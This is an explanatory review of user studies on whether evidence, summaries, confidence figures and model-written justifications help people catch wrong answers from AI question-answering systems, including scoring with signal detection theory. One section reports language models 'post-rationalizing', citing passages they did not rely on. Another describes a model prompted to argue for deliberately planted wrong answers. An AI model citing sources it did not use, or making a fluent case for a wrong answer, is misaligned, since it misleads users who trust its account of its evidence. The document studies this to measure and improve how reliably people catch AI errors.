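# Do explanations help people detect errors in AI question-answering systems? User studies of extractive and abstractive evidence

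## What the experiments ask and what users are shown

Question-answering systems, such as search engines, voice assistants and chatbots, take a question in ordinary language and return an answer, often after retrieving documents. Since some answers are wrong, many systems also show a quoted sentence, a short summary, an argument or a link to support the answer. Researchers call any of these an explanation, whether or not it reflects how the system reached the answer. They run user studies to learn whether explanations help people with error detection, which means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

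In each trial of such a study, the participant gets a question, the system's answer and perhaps some supporting text, then accepts or rejects the answer. In *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had participants imagine asking questions of an assistant named Norby, whose answers could be right or wrong, and did not let them look anything up. An example in their appendix uses the question "How many seasons of Marco Polo are there?", about a Netflix television series, and presents the system's answer, "two", in five forms.

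| Form | What comes with the answer "two" | Voice or screen |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | Nothing | Voice |
| Answer with confidence | "I am 41 percent confident" | Voice |
| Abstractive summary | The confidence, the title of a Wikipedia article, and a newly written sentence: "Netflix cancelled the show after two seasons", because it had lost 200 million dollars | Voice |
| Evidence sentence | The confidence, the title, and one sentence copied from the article, dated December 2016: "Netflix announced they had canceled 'Marco Polo' after two seasons" | Both |
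| Evidence passage | The confidence, the title, the same copied sentence and the three after it, on the reported loss, an actor's roles in each season and the show's origins at the network Starz | Both |

The answer is right, but a participant who hears only "two" can check it only against memory. The confidence figure is misleading in this case. González and colleagues calibrated the system's confidence, so answers given at 41 percent should be right about 41 percent of the time, and a participant who relied on that figure alone should reject this one. Any of the three texts is enough to confirm the answer, because each states the number of seasons.

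The texts still differ in how closely they follow the source. Wikipedia attributes the report of a 200-million-dollar loss to unnamed sources of *The Hollywood Reporter* and does not explicitly call the loss the reason for the cancellation. The summary drops the attribution and presents the loss as the cause. This doesn't affect a question about the number of seasons, but rewriting, unlike copying, can introduce this kind of change.

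### How a system arrives at an answer and its evidence

The system behind the Marco Polo example had a retrieve-then-read design, the state of the art in 2020 and 2021. It was Dense Passage Retrieval, which González and colleagues trained on questions that people had typed into Google. It works like this:

1. The software cuts every Wikipedia article into passages of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words).
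2. One neural network, E_P, turns each passage p into a vector, a long list of numbers. Another, E_Q, does the same for the question q.
3. The retriever scores each passage by the dot product of the two vectors, sim(q, p) = E_Q(q)ᵀE_P(p), and keeps the passages with the highest scores.
4. A further network, the reader, scores each of those passages as a place to find the answer, and also scores every candidate string of words inside it.
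5. The system multiplies the passage score by the string score and returns the string with the highest product.

Providing evidence takes the system almost no extra work. The evidence sentence is the one containing its chosen answer, and the evidence passage is the whole 100-token chunk. Because the system could only copy text, González and colleagues wrote the summaries by hand, keeping each to the length of the evidence sentence. Their experiment therefore shows how careful human summaries affect users, but gives only indirect evidence about a model's summaries.

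The system extracts its answer from the passage, so even a wrong answer always appears in the evidence. Finding an answer such as "two" in the text therefore doesn't show that it is correct. The user has to check whether the text supports it as the answer to the question.

A current language model with search writes its answer instead of copying it. According to Google's documentation for developers who connect its Gemini models to web search, the model first determines whether a search would improve the answer. If so, it writes and runs one or more queries, processes the results and composes a reply. The reply comes with a separate block of data that lists the web sources and links parts of the answer, marked by their first and last characters, to entries in that list. Google supplies sample code that uses this data to insert numbered links into the text. For "Who won the euro 2024?" the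 documentation gives a two-sentence reply about Spain's victory, with the first sentence linked to Al Jazeera and the second to both Al Jazeera and UEFA. Users of an interface built this way see a link instead of the sentence shown to participants in the 2021 study, so they have to open the page to find the evidence.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes models that write text and citation markers in one pass from those that draft the answer first and then add or check citations in a separate step. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) reports that two systems that added citations after writing, one built on GPT-4 and the other Gemini, had low citation precision and coverage. It attributes this to the systems treating shared words as support.

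The most widely seen answers of this kind are Google's AI Overviews, the generated replies at the top of its search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 7,583 of them in March and April 2026 and divided them into 98,020 individual claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0 percent of those claims, but readers see links whether or not the claims are supported. In one overview, the Artemis II mission orbited the Moon, while the cited pages described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Most of the unsupported claims were ones that the cited pages did not address, and some of those may well be true. A language model checked the claims, and two human annotators who reviewed a sample of 100 verdicts agreed with 98 of them.

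### Copied text, condensed text and argued text

Extractive evidence is text copied word for word from a source. It can be an evidence sentence, which contains the answer, or an evidence passage, which includes several sentences around it. Copying preserves the wording but doesn't make the selection neutral, because the software usually has an answer before it picks the text. Dense Passage Retrieval shows the passage that its answer came from. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, used the three paragraphs of an article that best matched the words of the answer and of the field it was meant to fill. Both methods show a wrong answer alongside the real text that most resembles it.

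An abstractive summary is newly written text that condenses what the sources say. It can omit or distort information, as the Marco Polo summary did. But it isn't written to support the system's answer, so a faithful summary of the Wikipedia passage would read the same if the system had answered "three".

For a model-written explanation, a language model writes an argument for an answer or verdict, and the argument changes with the answer it is given. The study by Irons and colleagues shows this most clearly because they published their prompt. It gave a model the article and one answer, with the instruction to "justify why this answer is appropriate". About 30 percent of the answers that participants saw were deliberately wrong. For example, one field asked where a study had taken place, and the researchers replaced the correct answer, Scotland, with Alberta, Canada. The model sometimes explained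 why a planted answer was wrong, and the researchers kept those replies. But the instruction was the same for correct and planted answers, and a user who read a fluent case for Alberta was not shown the case for Scotland.

Real products can mix these categories in a single paragraph, as when a chatbot quotes one page, condenses another and argues for a conclusion. The experiments separate the categories so that researchers can see how each one affects people's decisions.

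### Showing the reasoning, winning trust and catching errors

People want an explanation to do at least three things: show how the system reached its answer, raise the user's trust, and help the user catch mistakes. These goals are easily confused. González and colleagues, for example, ask whether "explaining the system's reasoning" improves error detection, which treats the evidence shown to users as if it were that reasoning.

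The passage a current system cites may not be the source of its answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) uses the term "post-rationalization" for cases where a model settles on an answer without regard to the documents and then searches them for something to cite. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means writing answers from retrieved text.) In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested for this by giving a model five retrieved passages and having it answer with one citation per sentence. They then copied four words from the model's own sentence into a passage it had not cited, and ran it again. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model first named Heath Ledger and cited the article on Ledger. After the four words were added to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited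 the cartoon summary instead.

On two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven moved in this way. The rate was one in eleven on a third set and about one in 34 on a set drawn from the wider web. These figures come from an open model with seven billion parameters, far smaller than the systems most people use. They count how often a planted phrase attracts a citation, which is only indirect evidence of how often citations in ordinary use differ from the source the model really used. They do show that a model can cite text it did not rely on, even when it cites as it writes.

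For catching errors, it may not matter much whether the model used the article it cites. Anyone who follows the original citation to the article on Ledger can confirm the answer either way. The moved citation does harm, because a careful reader who opens the cartoon summary finds no real support and may reject a correct answer. Conversely, in a retrieve-then-read system the answer does come from the evidence passage, but the passage can still mislead users if the reader network picked the wrong words from it.

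Users can also come to trust a system more without getting better at detecting its errors. Google's documentation recommends citations to developers as a way to "build user trust by showing the sources for the model's claims". If citations raise trust by the same amount for every answer, users will accept more of the right answers and more of the wrong ones, and will be no better at telling them apart. A questionnaire about trust would not reveal this, but it would show up in a record of which answers users accepted and rejected, which is what studies of error detection collect.

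### Appropriate reliance

The goal behind these studies predates language models. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on autopilots, factory controls and similar machinery, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it, because workload, self-confidence and available time also affect what people do.

Misuse means relying on automation where it fails. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse means rejecting automation that works, as operators in some paper mills did with automated controllers. Appropriate reliance avoids both. Lee and See expect this when people's trust is calibrated, meaning that their trust matches what the automation can do. Too much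 trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse.

However, calibration toward a whole system is too coarse for question answering. Someone who knows that a system is right half the time is perfectly calibrated but still cannot tell which answers are right. Lee and See's term "temporal specificity" comes closer. It describes trust that follows a machine's capability from moment to moment, which in question answering means from answer to answer.

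*From Process to Evidence* (2026), on lawyers' use of AI, defines appropriate reliance on each output as adopting it if it is correct and rejecting it if it is not, and measures how often people do each. Accepting a wrong answer is then over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these things, cautions that people who accept everything an accurate system suggests will perform well but are merely complying. The cited pages supported 89 percent of the claims that Xu and colleagues checked, so a reader who accepted every claim would have missed the 11 percent that the pages did not support.

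## How the experiments are set up

### Questions, errors and base rates

Experimenters look for questions that participants can't answer unaided, because participants who already know the correct answer will judge the system's answer from memory, whatever text comes with it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, wrote 32 yes-or-no questions from two National Geographic Kids books of odd facts. They tested the questions on 50 people and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly.

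When most people get one of these yes-or-no questions wrong, they probably already lean towards the wrong answer, because guessing would be right half the time. A wrong answer from the system then confirms what they believed. In the main experiment, participants who saw only the system's answer ended up agreeing with it 78 percent of the time when it was wrong and 67 percent when it was right. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on difficult questions may limit how far the results generalise.

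Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, made the task hard in another way, by using claims that crowdworkers had written to fool other people. Participants without help judged 59 percent of them correctly. González and colleagues used real Google queries. Their participants judged 57 percent of answers correctly when the answers were shown on their own, not far above guessing, so they can't have known many of the answers beforehand.

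The experiments also need wrong answers. González et al. and Si et al. used their systems' own mistakes. Irons et al. had no mistakes to use because their model had filled in all 15 fields correctly, five for each of three articles. So they prompted for "plausible but incorrect answers" and edited the results to match the correct answers in format and detail, so that participants couldn't identify the wrong ones by appearance.

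Planting errors gives the experimenter control, but planted errors may differ from the ones a system makes on its own. A question-answering system often goes wrong when a passage resembles an answer but isn't one, so its mistakes tend to come with misleading text. A planted wrong location, such as Alberta, contradicts the article outright, so anyone who finds the right paragraph can catch it. Studies with planted errors may therefore overstate how much source text helps people catch a system's own mistakes.

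The right answers shown to users may also not come from a model. In *QED*, Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) combined 50 wrong guesses from a real model with 50 right answers that the model had missed, chosen to keep the task challenging. They added the explanations by hand, so no existing system had produced the full set of answers and explanations that the raters judged.

The base rate is the share of correct answers in the set that participants see. González et al., Kim et al. and Lamm et al. set it at 50 percent, and Irons et al. set it at 70 percent. In the study by Si et al., half of the claims were true, but the model's verdicts on the claims were correct 78 percent of the time.

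When half of the AI's answers are wrong, participants can't score well by accepting everything. In earlier studies, this strategy could work, which made the results hard to interpret. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that explanations had improved people's decisions only in studies where the AI alone beat both the people and the human-AI team. In such studies, anything that makes people more likely to follow the AI raises their scores. But a 50 percent error rate is less realistic, and participants who are used to a mostly correct assistant may expect the same accuracy and accept too many answers.

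Some experimenters correct participants' expectations of the system's accuracy by telling them how often it is wrong. Lamm and colleagues told raters that the system was wrong "about half of the time". Kim and colleagues didn't give participants the error rate or tell them after each question whether the answer was right. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can't call a decision biased unless the participant had enough information to work out the best one. Participants need to know how decisions will be scored and, in most designs, how common each outcome is. Of 39 studies that claimed to find flawed decisions, only 10 met this standard in at least one condition.

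There is a case for not telling participants the base rate of errors, since real users don't know it either. Randomly assigned groups remain comparable because they all lack the same information. However, the experimenter loses a benchmark for how far either group fell short of sensible behaviour.

Participants can also learn from feedback how often the system is right. González and colleagues don't give this rate in the instructions they printed, but they do mention that the bonus might show as negative during the experiment. If participants could see a running total, they learned whether an answer was right only after accepting it. Cautious participants would then have had less to learn from than trusting ones.

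### Filtering the items

Before drawing their sample, González and colleagues manually removed several kinds of item, including ambiguous questions ("when was King Kong released?" fits several films) and questions whose official answer was wrong. Those removals are hard to object to. The researchers also removed answers of the wrong type, such as a place when the question asked for a date. Participants could have caught those errors without any evidence, so removing them increased the share of cases in which evidence can matter.

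Of the removals, excluding right answers with irrelevant evidence had the clearest effect on the results. For example, when asked who plays Oscar in *The Office*, the system correctly named Oscar Nuñez but gave as evidence only that he is a Cuban-American actor and comedian. A careful participant would find no support in this evidence and may well reject the right answer, which is called a false reject. A participant who gets only the answer and a confidence figure never sees the evidence. The filter therefore removes a type of failure that can occur only in the explanation conditions.

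Suppose a system gives 100 right answers, 10 of them with irrelevant evidence, and participants reject 20 percent of the well-supported answers and 80 percent of those with irrelevant evidence. They reject 18 and 8 answers respectively, for a false-reject rate of 26 percent. Filtering out the 10 answers with irrelevant evidence lowers the rate to 20 percent, although neither the system nor its users have improved.

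González and colleagues filtered out correct answers with poor evidence, which is reasonable because they wanted to learn whether sound evidence helps. They also report that the system produced such items less often than items with proper evidence. But their results describe a system that never gives poor evidence for a correct answer, and current products do. For example, the filter would remove any true claim in Google's AI Overviews that the cited pages don't address. Si and colleagues kept such gaps in their study. For nearly one claim in five, the ten retrieved paragraphs lacked at least some of the sentences needed to settle it.

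### Comparison conditions

Almost any information looks helpful when compared with a bare answer. When González and colleagues presented answers by voice, adding only the confidence figure raised detection accuracy (the share of all answers that users judged correctly) from 57 to 68 percent. They therefore compared each explanation with a baseline that gave the answer and its confidence. They note that the study by Lamm and colleagues lacked this comparison.

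Si and colleagues showed their comparison group only the claim. Another group also read model-written explanations that included the model's verdict. The second group judged 74 percent of claims correctly, against 59 percent for the comparison group, but the design can't separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the verdict. Participants could have scored about 78 percent by copying every verdict without reading the reasoning.

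Other studies include the source text in the comparison condition. Irons and colleagues gave one group the full article as a PDF, which shows what people lose, and how much time they save, when they read something shorter. In *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers* (2022), all raters saw the passage but only some saw highlighting on it, so a difference between the groups would reflect the highlighting. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) let every participant open two evidence documents, even participants whose "explanation" only restated the verdict and its certainty. Their experiment therefore measures what an explanation adds when people can also open the evidence, which may be much less than it adds when they have no evidence.

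Confidence is a fair competitor only if the figures are accurate, and neural networks are often overconfident. González and colleagues corrected theirs by temperature scaling, a method that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) proposed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. The network gives each candidate answer k a raw score z_k. The confidence in its top answer is then

confidence = max_k [ exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T) ]

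At T = 1, the confidence is the network's original figure. The experimenter tries different values of T on a separate set of questions with known answers and keeps the one that makes those answers most probable overall. A value above 1 pulls the candidates' probabilities closer together. For example, with three candidates scored 4, 2 and 1, confidence in the first falls from 84 percent at T = 1 to 53 percent at T = 3. The system still gives the same answer, because dividing all the scores by the same number doesn't change which is highest.

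Language models are still often overconfident. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of models that moderate online content, reports best-fitting temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0. It also found that scaling did not change how items ranked by confidence, so the corrected confidence scores separated right from wrong decisions no better than the original scores.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes an extreme case. Raw scores were unavailable, so the paper derived substitutes from the probabilities that a model stated for its answers to medical questions. The best temperature was about 48, which compressed stated probabilities of 50 to 100 percent into a range of 50 to 62 percent. Such a model would give participants in a user study well-calibrated probabilities, but very little help in deciding which answers to reject.

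Calibration also depends on the mix of questions used to fit T. If the experimenter then selects questions so that exactly half of the answers are right, the mix changes and the confidence figures may no longer match the true rates of correct answers.

### The response that participants give

González and colleagues asked participants to accept or reject an answer. Irons and colleagues asked a nearly equivalent question, whether the answer was correct. Si and colleagues asked whether a claim was true or false. In some of their conditions, participants saw no verdict from the model, so they had nothing to accept. When participants did see a verdict, those who agreed with it may have reached the same conclusion independently.

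For yes-or-no questions, Kim and colleagues recorded each participant's own final answer, so anyone who disagreed with a wrong "yes" was automatically right. But with a question such as "How many seasons of Marco Polo are there?", a participant can correctly reject "three" without knowing the true number.

Warren and colleagues first asked participants to judge whether each claim was true or false. In three trial sessions where participants thought aloud, they read the evidence, decided for themselves and paid little attention to the AI's verdict or explanation. So the researchers changed the options to "Use AI prediction" or "Do more research" and set a limit of five minutes per claim. In two further sessions, participants paid more attention to the system.

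The new choice also changed what a refusal means. A participant who thinks a verdict is 60 percent likely to be right will side with the system when asked for true or false, and will accept the verdict when asked to accept or reject it with equal stakes either way. If the same participant can ask for more research without penalty, they may reasonably do that instead. Participants in the final experiment declined to use about 27 percent of the correct predictions, but this isn't a false-reject rate in the sense of the other studies, because some of them may have believed the prediction and wanted more evidence. Warren and colleagues anticipated this problem and asked everyone who chose more research why, with options including "The AI is incorrect" and "More information is needed to make a decision."

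### Payment

González and colleagues paid 10 dollars for taking part, plus a bonus. Accepting a right answer added 15 cents to the bonus, accepting a wrong one took away 15 cents, and rejecting changed nothing. Suppose a participant believes that an answer is right with probability p. The expected gain from accepting, in cents, is

15p − 15(1 − p) = 30p − 15

Rejecting earns zero, so a participant who wants to maximize earnings should accept when 30p − 15 is above zero, or when p is greater than one half. The answer about *Marco Polo* was given with 41 percent confidence, so someone who relied on that figure alone would expect to lose 2.7 cents by accepting.

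In general, if accepting an answer gains g when it is right and loses l when it is wrong, the participant should accept when p, the probability that it is right, is greater than l / (g + l). If the loss rises to 45 cents and the gain stays at 15 cents, the threshold becomes 45 / 60, or 75 percent. Accepting an answer that is 60 percent likely to be right gained 3 cents on average under the original scheme. Under the new one it loses 9 cents on average, so a sensible participant rejects it. Participants would therefore reject many more right answers, even though they were no worse at telling right from wrong.

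Hullman and colleagues recommend for this reason that experimenters pay and score participants by the same rule. González and colleagues come close. Their main measure, detection accuracy, gives credit for rejecting a wrong answer and the bonus doesn't, but participants do best on both by accepting answers that are more likely right than wrong and rejecting those that are more likely wrong. If accepting a wrong answer lost them 45 cents, participants would have to sacrifice accuracy to protect their earnings.

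The final bonus couldn't fall below zero, so a participant with a negative total near the end had nothing to lose by accepting even doubtful answers. This weakens the derivation of the one-half threshold, which also assumes that people care about average earnings and don't mind risk.

Many experiments have no such stakes. Irons, Kim and Warren and their colleagues all paid participants a flat amount, which gave them no financial reason to check carefully. Some of the false accepts (acceptances of wrong answers) in these studies may therefore come from indifference rather than the explanation. It is unclear how much this matters. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 studies of crowdworkers making decisions with AI and found that 52 mentioned a bonus, usually set by rule of thumb. Few studies had varied the stakes. One of those found that rewards affected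 overreliance, while another found no effect of stakes on trust. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) likewise concludes from earlier research that bonuses don't improve performance uniformly.

### Assigning participants and excluding some of them

In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one form of explanation. González and colleagues assigned 75 people to each of seven conditions, Irons and colleagues assigned 54 to each of three, and Si and colleagues assigned 16 to each of five. With groups of 16, a few unusually careful or gullible people can shift the average noticeably.

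A within-subjects design avoids this by showing every participant every form, as Kim and colleagues did with 308 participants and eight types of response. However, one trial can affect responses to the next. One participant called the absence of links "a red flag", and 29 said they had gone against the system's answer when it gave no sources. People who had never seen it give sources might not have noticed that any were missing. Warren and colleagues combined the two designs by showing each participant one type of explanation with a range of right and wrong, confident and unconfident predictions.

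Most of these experiments also restrict web searching. González and colleagues banned it and monitored whether the study window lost focus, which would detect a new browser tab but not a search on a phone. Kim and colleagues let participants open the system's links but asked them not to run their own searches. Such rules keep the experiment from partly measuring people's search skills, but they also rule out a check that a doubtful user at home can easily do.

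Irons and colleagues discarded a participant's work on an article if the participant never opened the PDF (in one group) or opened the supporting text for fewer than four of the five answers (in the other two). They also discarded articles finished in under 30 seconds, and replaced anyone who had two or more articles discarded. These rules exclude inattentive crowdworkers, but they also exclude people who accept answers without looking at the support, who may be common among ordinary users. The study's false-accept rates therefore apply to people who at least opened what they were given.

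Such choices can bias a result, so González and colleagues and Kim and colleagues preregistered theirs, filing their plans before collecting the final data. González and colleagues committed to five hypotheses and to dropping each participant's first four answers as practice. Kim and colleagues set three grounds for excluding participants and removed 12 of 320. Preregistration stops researchers from choosing an exclusion rule because it gives the result they hoped for, though the rule itself may still be a poor one.

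### Separating the explanation from the people and the questions

After the practice items, each condition in the study by González and colleagues yielded 75 × 36 = 2,700 judgements. These aren't 2,700 independent pieces of evidence, because each person contributed 36 of them and many people judged the same question. González and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, written in the notation of their statistics software as a ~ c + (1|w) + (1|q). In the usual form for outcomes that are either right or wrong, it reads

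log[ P / (1 − P) ] = β₀ + β_c + u_w + v_q

P is the probability that worker w judges question q correctly in condition c. The term β_c is the effect of the condition, which the experimenter wants to know, u_w is how good the worker is in general, and v_q is how easy the question is. The model treats the workers and questions as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each group varies.

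The worker term is necessary because each worker belongs to only one condition. If a few very trusting people land in the same group, their many false accepts can look like an effect of the explanation, and an analysis that treats every judgement as independent will greatly overstate the certainty of that effect. The question term, v_q, guards against a similar mistake about the questions. González and colleagues found that the same 30 percent of their questions frequently misled users. Without v_q, the analysis would count each person misled by the same question as separate evidence about explanations in general, when much of that evidence is about that one question.

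Kim and colleagues also included both terms. The accuracy model in *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers* did too, and added a term for the number of tasks a rater had already done, since people improve or tire as they do more tasks. Irons and colleagues instead averaged each participant's judgements and compared these averages between groups using analysis of variance. This accounts for differences between people but not between items. With only 15 fields, one planted answer with an unusually convincing explanation could noticeably raise the whole group's false-accept rate.

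## How users' judgements are scored

Each trial has four possible outcomes, because the system's answer is either right or wrong and the user either accepts or rejects it.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Correct accept | False reject |
| Answer is wrong | False accept | Correct reject |

The false-accept rate, FA, is the share of wrong answers that users accept, and the false-reject rate, FR, is the share of right answers that they reject. Some papers call FA the false positive rate. An FA of 34 percent means users accepted 34 of every 100 wrong answers. It doesn't mean 34 of every 100 accepted answers were wrong, because that share also depends on how many answers were wrong.

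Detection accuracy combines the two rates. Suppose a share b of the answers is right (the base rate). Users accept a share 1 − FR of those, and they reject a share 1 − FA of the remaining 1 − b. The share of all answers that they judge correctly is therefore

accuracy = b(1 − FR) + (1 − b)(1 − FA)

When González and colleagues presented answers by voice with only a confidence figure, accuracy was 68.1 percent and FA was 40 percent. With an evidence sentence as well, accuracy was 75.6 percent and FA was 34 percent. Their text doesn't give the share of right answers that users accepted, but it can be calculated from the formula. At b = 0.5, the first condition gives 0.681 = 0.5(1 − FR) + 0.5(0.60), so users accepted about 76 percent of the right answers. The same calculation gives about 85 percent for the condition with the evidence sentence.

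These calculated figures are slightly uncertain because b is about one half, not exactly. Each participant saw 20 right and 20 wrong answers, but the figures cover only the 36 that remain after four practice answers are removed, and those four may not have been evenly split. Even if all four had been right, or all four wrong, the figures would change by only two or three percentage points.

### Sensitivity and acceptance bias

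Users can reduce false accepts just by rejecting more answers, right or wrong, and accuracy doesn't reveal this shift. If half the answers are right, users who reject 30 percent of the right answers and accept 30 percent of the wrong ones score 70 percent, as do users who reject 10 percent of the right answers and accept 50 percent of the wrong ones. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports a case in which overall accuracy was similar across several designs of AI assistance, but users required less evidence when the AI recommended an answer.

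Signal detection theory separates the two things that accuracy mixes. It assumes that each answer gives the user some impression of how well supported it is. The impressions from right answers and from wrong answers form two bell curves with the same spread but different averages, and the user accepts any answer above a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Acceptance bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If H is the share of right answers that users accept (1 − FR), then

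d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(FA)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent becomes about −1. Someone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0. A negative c means a tendency to accept answers, and a positive c means a tendency to reject them. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) use the measures this way in *Beyond AI advice*. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats errors as the signal to detect, which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c.

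| Spoken condition | Accuracy (reported) | FA (reported) | H (calculated) | d′ (calculated) | c (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 68.1% | 40% | 76% | 0.713 − (−0.253) = 0.97 | −0.23 |
| Evidence sentence | 75.6% | 34% | 85% | 1.045 − (−0.412) = 1.46 | −0.32 |

The evidence sentence made users better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With it, they accepted 85 percent of the right answers and 34 percent of the wrong ones. With confidence alone, their d′ was 0.97, so if they had been strict enough to accept only 34 percent of the wrong answers, they would have accepted only 71 percent of the right ones. The evidence sentence also came with a slight shift in bias towards accepting, but the shift was too small to support a conclusion.

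Bias also accounts for few of the remaining mistakes. When half the answers are right and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the best threshold is the midpoint, c = 0. Users with a d′ of 1.46 would score about 77 percent there, only one point more than they did. To score much higher, they would need to be better able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Other kinds of explanation haven't reliably improved sensitivity. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten sets of human decisions made with AI advice, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 34 percent of the cases where it was right and about 20 percent of those where it was wrong. These rates imply a d′ of only about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, which indicates a marked reluctance to take advice. Four of the datasets included conditions with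 explanations, such as highlighted words or similar examples, but these showed no clear overall pattern in either measure. The bias differs from that in the spoken study, plausibly because people who have already judged a skin lesion have an opinion to defend, which people asking a factual question often lack.

### Averages across users and questions

The d′ values for the spoken conditions are calculated from averages over 75 people per condition, which can distort them. Suppose two users both have a d′ of 2, but a lenient one accepts 98 percent of right answers and 50 percent of wrong ones, while a strict one accepts 50 percent of right answers and 2 percent of wrong ones. On average, they accept 74 percent of right answers and 26 percent of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of only 1.28. An explanation that made the two users equally cautious would raise this pooled d′ even if neither became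 better at spotting errors.

Differences between questions cause a similar problem. An FA of 34 percent could mean that a third of users accepted each wrong answer, or that all users accepted the same third of the wrong answers. In the study by González and colleagues, 30 percent of questions repeatedly misled people, so the actual pattern lies somewhere between these extremes, and a single d′ doesn't describe any particular question well.

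A better method is to model the decision to accept, with separate terms for users and questions:

Φ⁻¹[P(accept)] = −c + d′x + u_w + v_q

Here x is +½ for a right answer and −½ for a wrong one, u_w is how lenient worker w is in general, and v_q is how acceptable the answer to question q seems. González and colleagues used a mixed-effects model with similar terms, but it predicted whether each judgement was correct, so it can't separate sensitivity from bias.

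Calculating d′ for each person separately avoids pooling but can give an infinite score. A participant who sees five wrong answers and rejects them all has an FA of zero, and Φ⁻¹(0) is minus infinity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends adding one half to each count, which turns 0 out of 5 into 0.5 out of 6, or 8 percent. The score is then finite but depends heavily on the correction. Participants in the study by Irons and colleagues saw only four or five planted errors each, too few for a precise individual score.

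### When most answers are right

Half of the answers in the spoken study were wrong, but people wouldn't keep using a product that failed that often. Suppose a system is right 95 percent of the time and its users accept and reject at the rates measured with the evidence sentence. Then

accuracy = 0.95 × 0.852 + 0.05 × 0.66 = 0.84

If a system answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, a user who accepted every answer without reading it would score 95 percent. The careful users would catch 33 of the 50 wrong answers but also reject about 141 of the right ones, for a score of about 84 percent. At these rates, checking makes users less accurate than accepting everything whenever the system is right more than about 82 percent of the time.

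The two kinds of mistake rarely matter equally, though. Let rejecting a right answer cost 1 unit and accepting a wrong one cost k units. Compared with accepting everything, checking costs b × FR units per answer in false rejects and saves k(1 − b)(1 − FA) in errors caught. It pays when

k > b × FR / [(1 − b)(1 − FA)] = 0.141 / 0.033 ≈ 4.3

Checking is worthwhile if a false accept is more than about 4.3 times as bad as a false reject. If a false reject means a minute of further searching, accepting a wrong drug dose is easily that much worse, but accepting a wrong number of television seasons probably isn't. With confidence alone, the break-even ratio is about 7.5, so the evidence sentence makes checking worthwhile at lower stakes. For a system that is right 99 percent of the time, the ratio rises to about 22 even with the evidence sentence.

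Checking also reduces the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If users accept every answer from the system that is 95 percent accurate, 5 in every 100 answers they accept are wrong. Among the answers that the careful users accept, only about 2 in 100 are wrong.

These ratios assume that users keep the same threshold at every base rate, but a sensible user would move it. In signal detection theory, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

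c* = ln[k(1 − b) / b] / d′

At b = 0.95, k = 1 and d′ = 1.46, this gives c* = −2.0. A user with that threshold would accept nearly every right answer and about 90 percent of the wrong ones, for a score of 95.2 percent. Even the best possible use of the evidence sentence would therefore score only 0.2 percentage points higher than accepting every answer. A high false-accept rate may be the best policy when errors are rare and do little harm, so it is not always a sign of carelessness. When errors do serious harm, the same formula gives a much stricter threshold.

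### Whether people miss more errors when errors are rare

Users may also change their behaviour without calculating anything. Psychologists have long found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, an effect called the prevalence effect. The size of the effect varies. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) reports that people in a visual search experiment found 48.4 percent of targets at moderate prevalence and 43.5 percent at low prevalence.

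Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, report a larger effect in their reanalysis of an experiment in which students classified images of blood cells as cancerous or not. When only 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, a proportion the students knew in advance, they missed 51.1 percent of the cancerous cells on average. Majority votes of seven students did no better and seemed to miss even more, because voting amplifies a mistake that most people make.

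The students also raised fewer false alarms when cancerous cells were rare, so much of the change was probably a shift to a stricter threshold. The formula for c* shows that some shift of this kind is sensible. Whether the students shifted too far depends on how harmful each kind of error is, and missing a cancer is usually far worse than a false alarm.

These participants judged images without AI assistance. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) addresses AI errors more directly. Participants had to decide whether a picture contained a perfect letter T among similar shapes. A simulated AI drew a box around any shape it identified as a T, and the researchers varied how often it was correct, from 50 to 95 percent.

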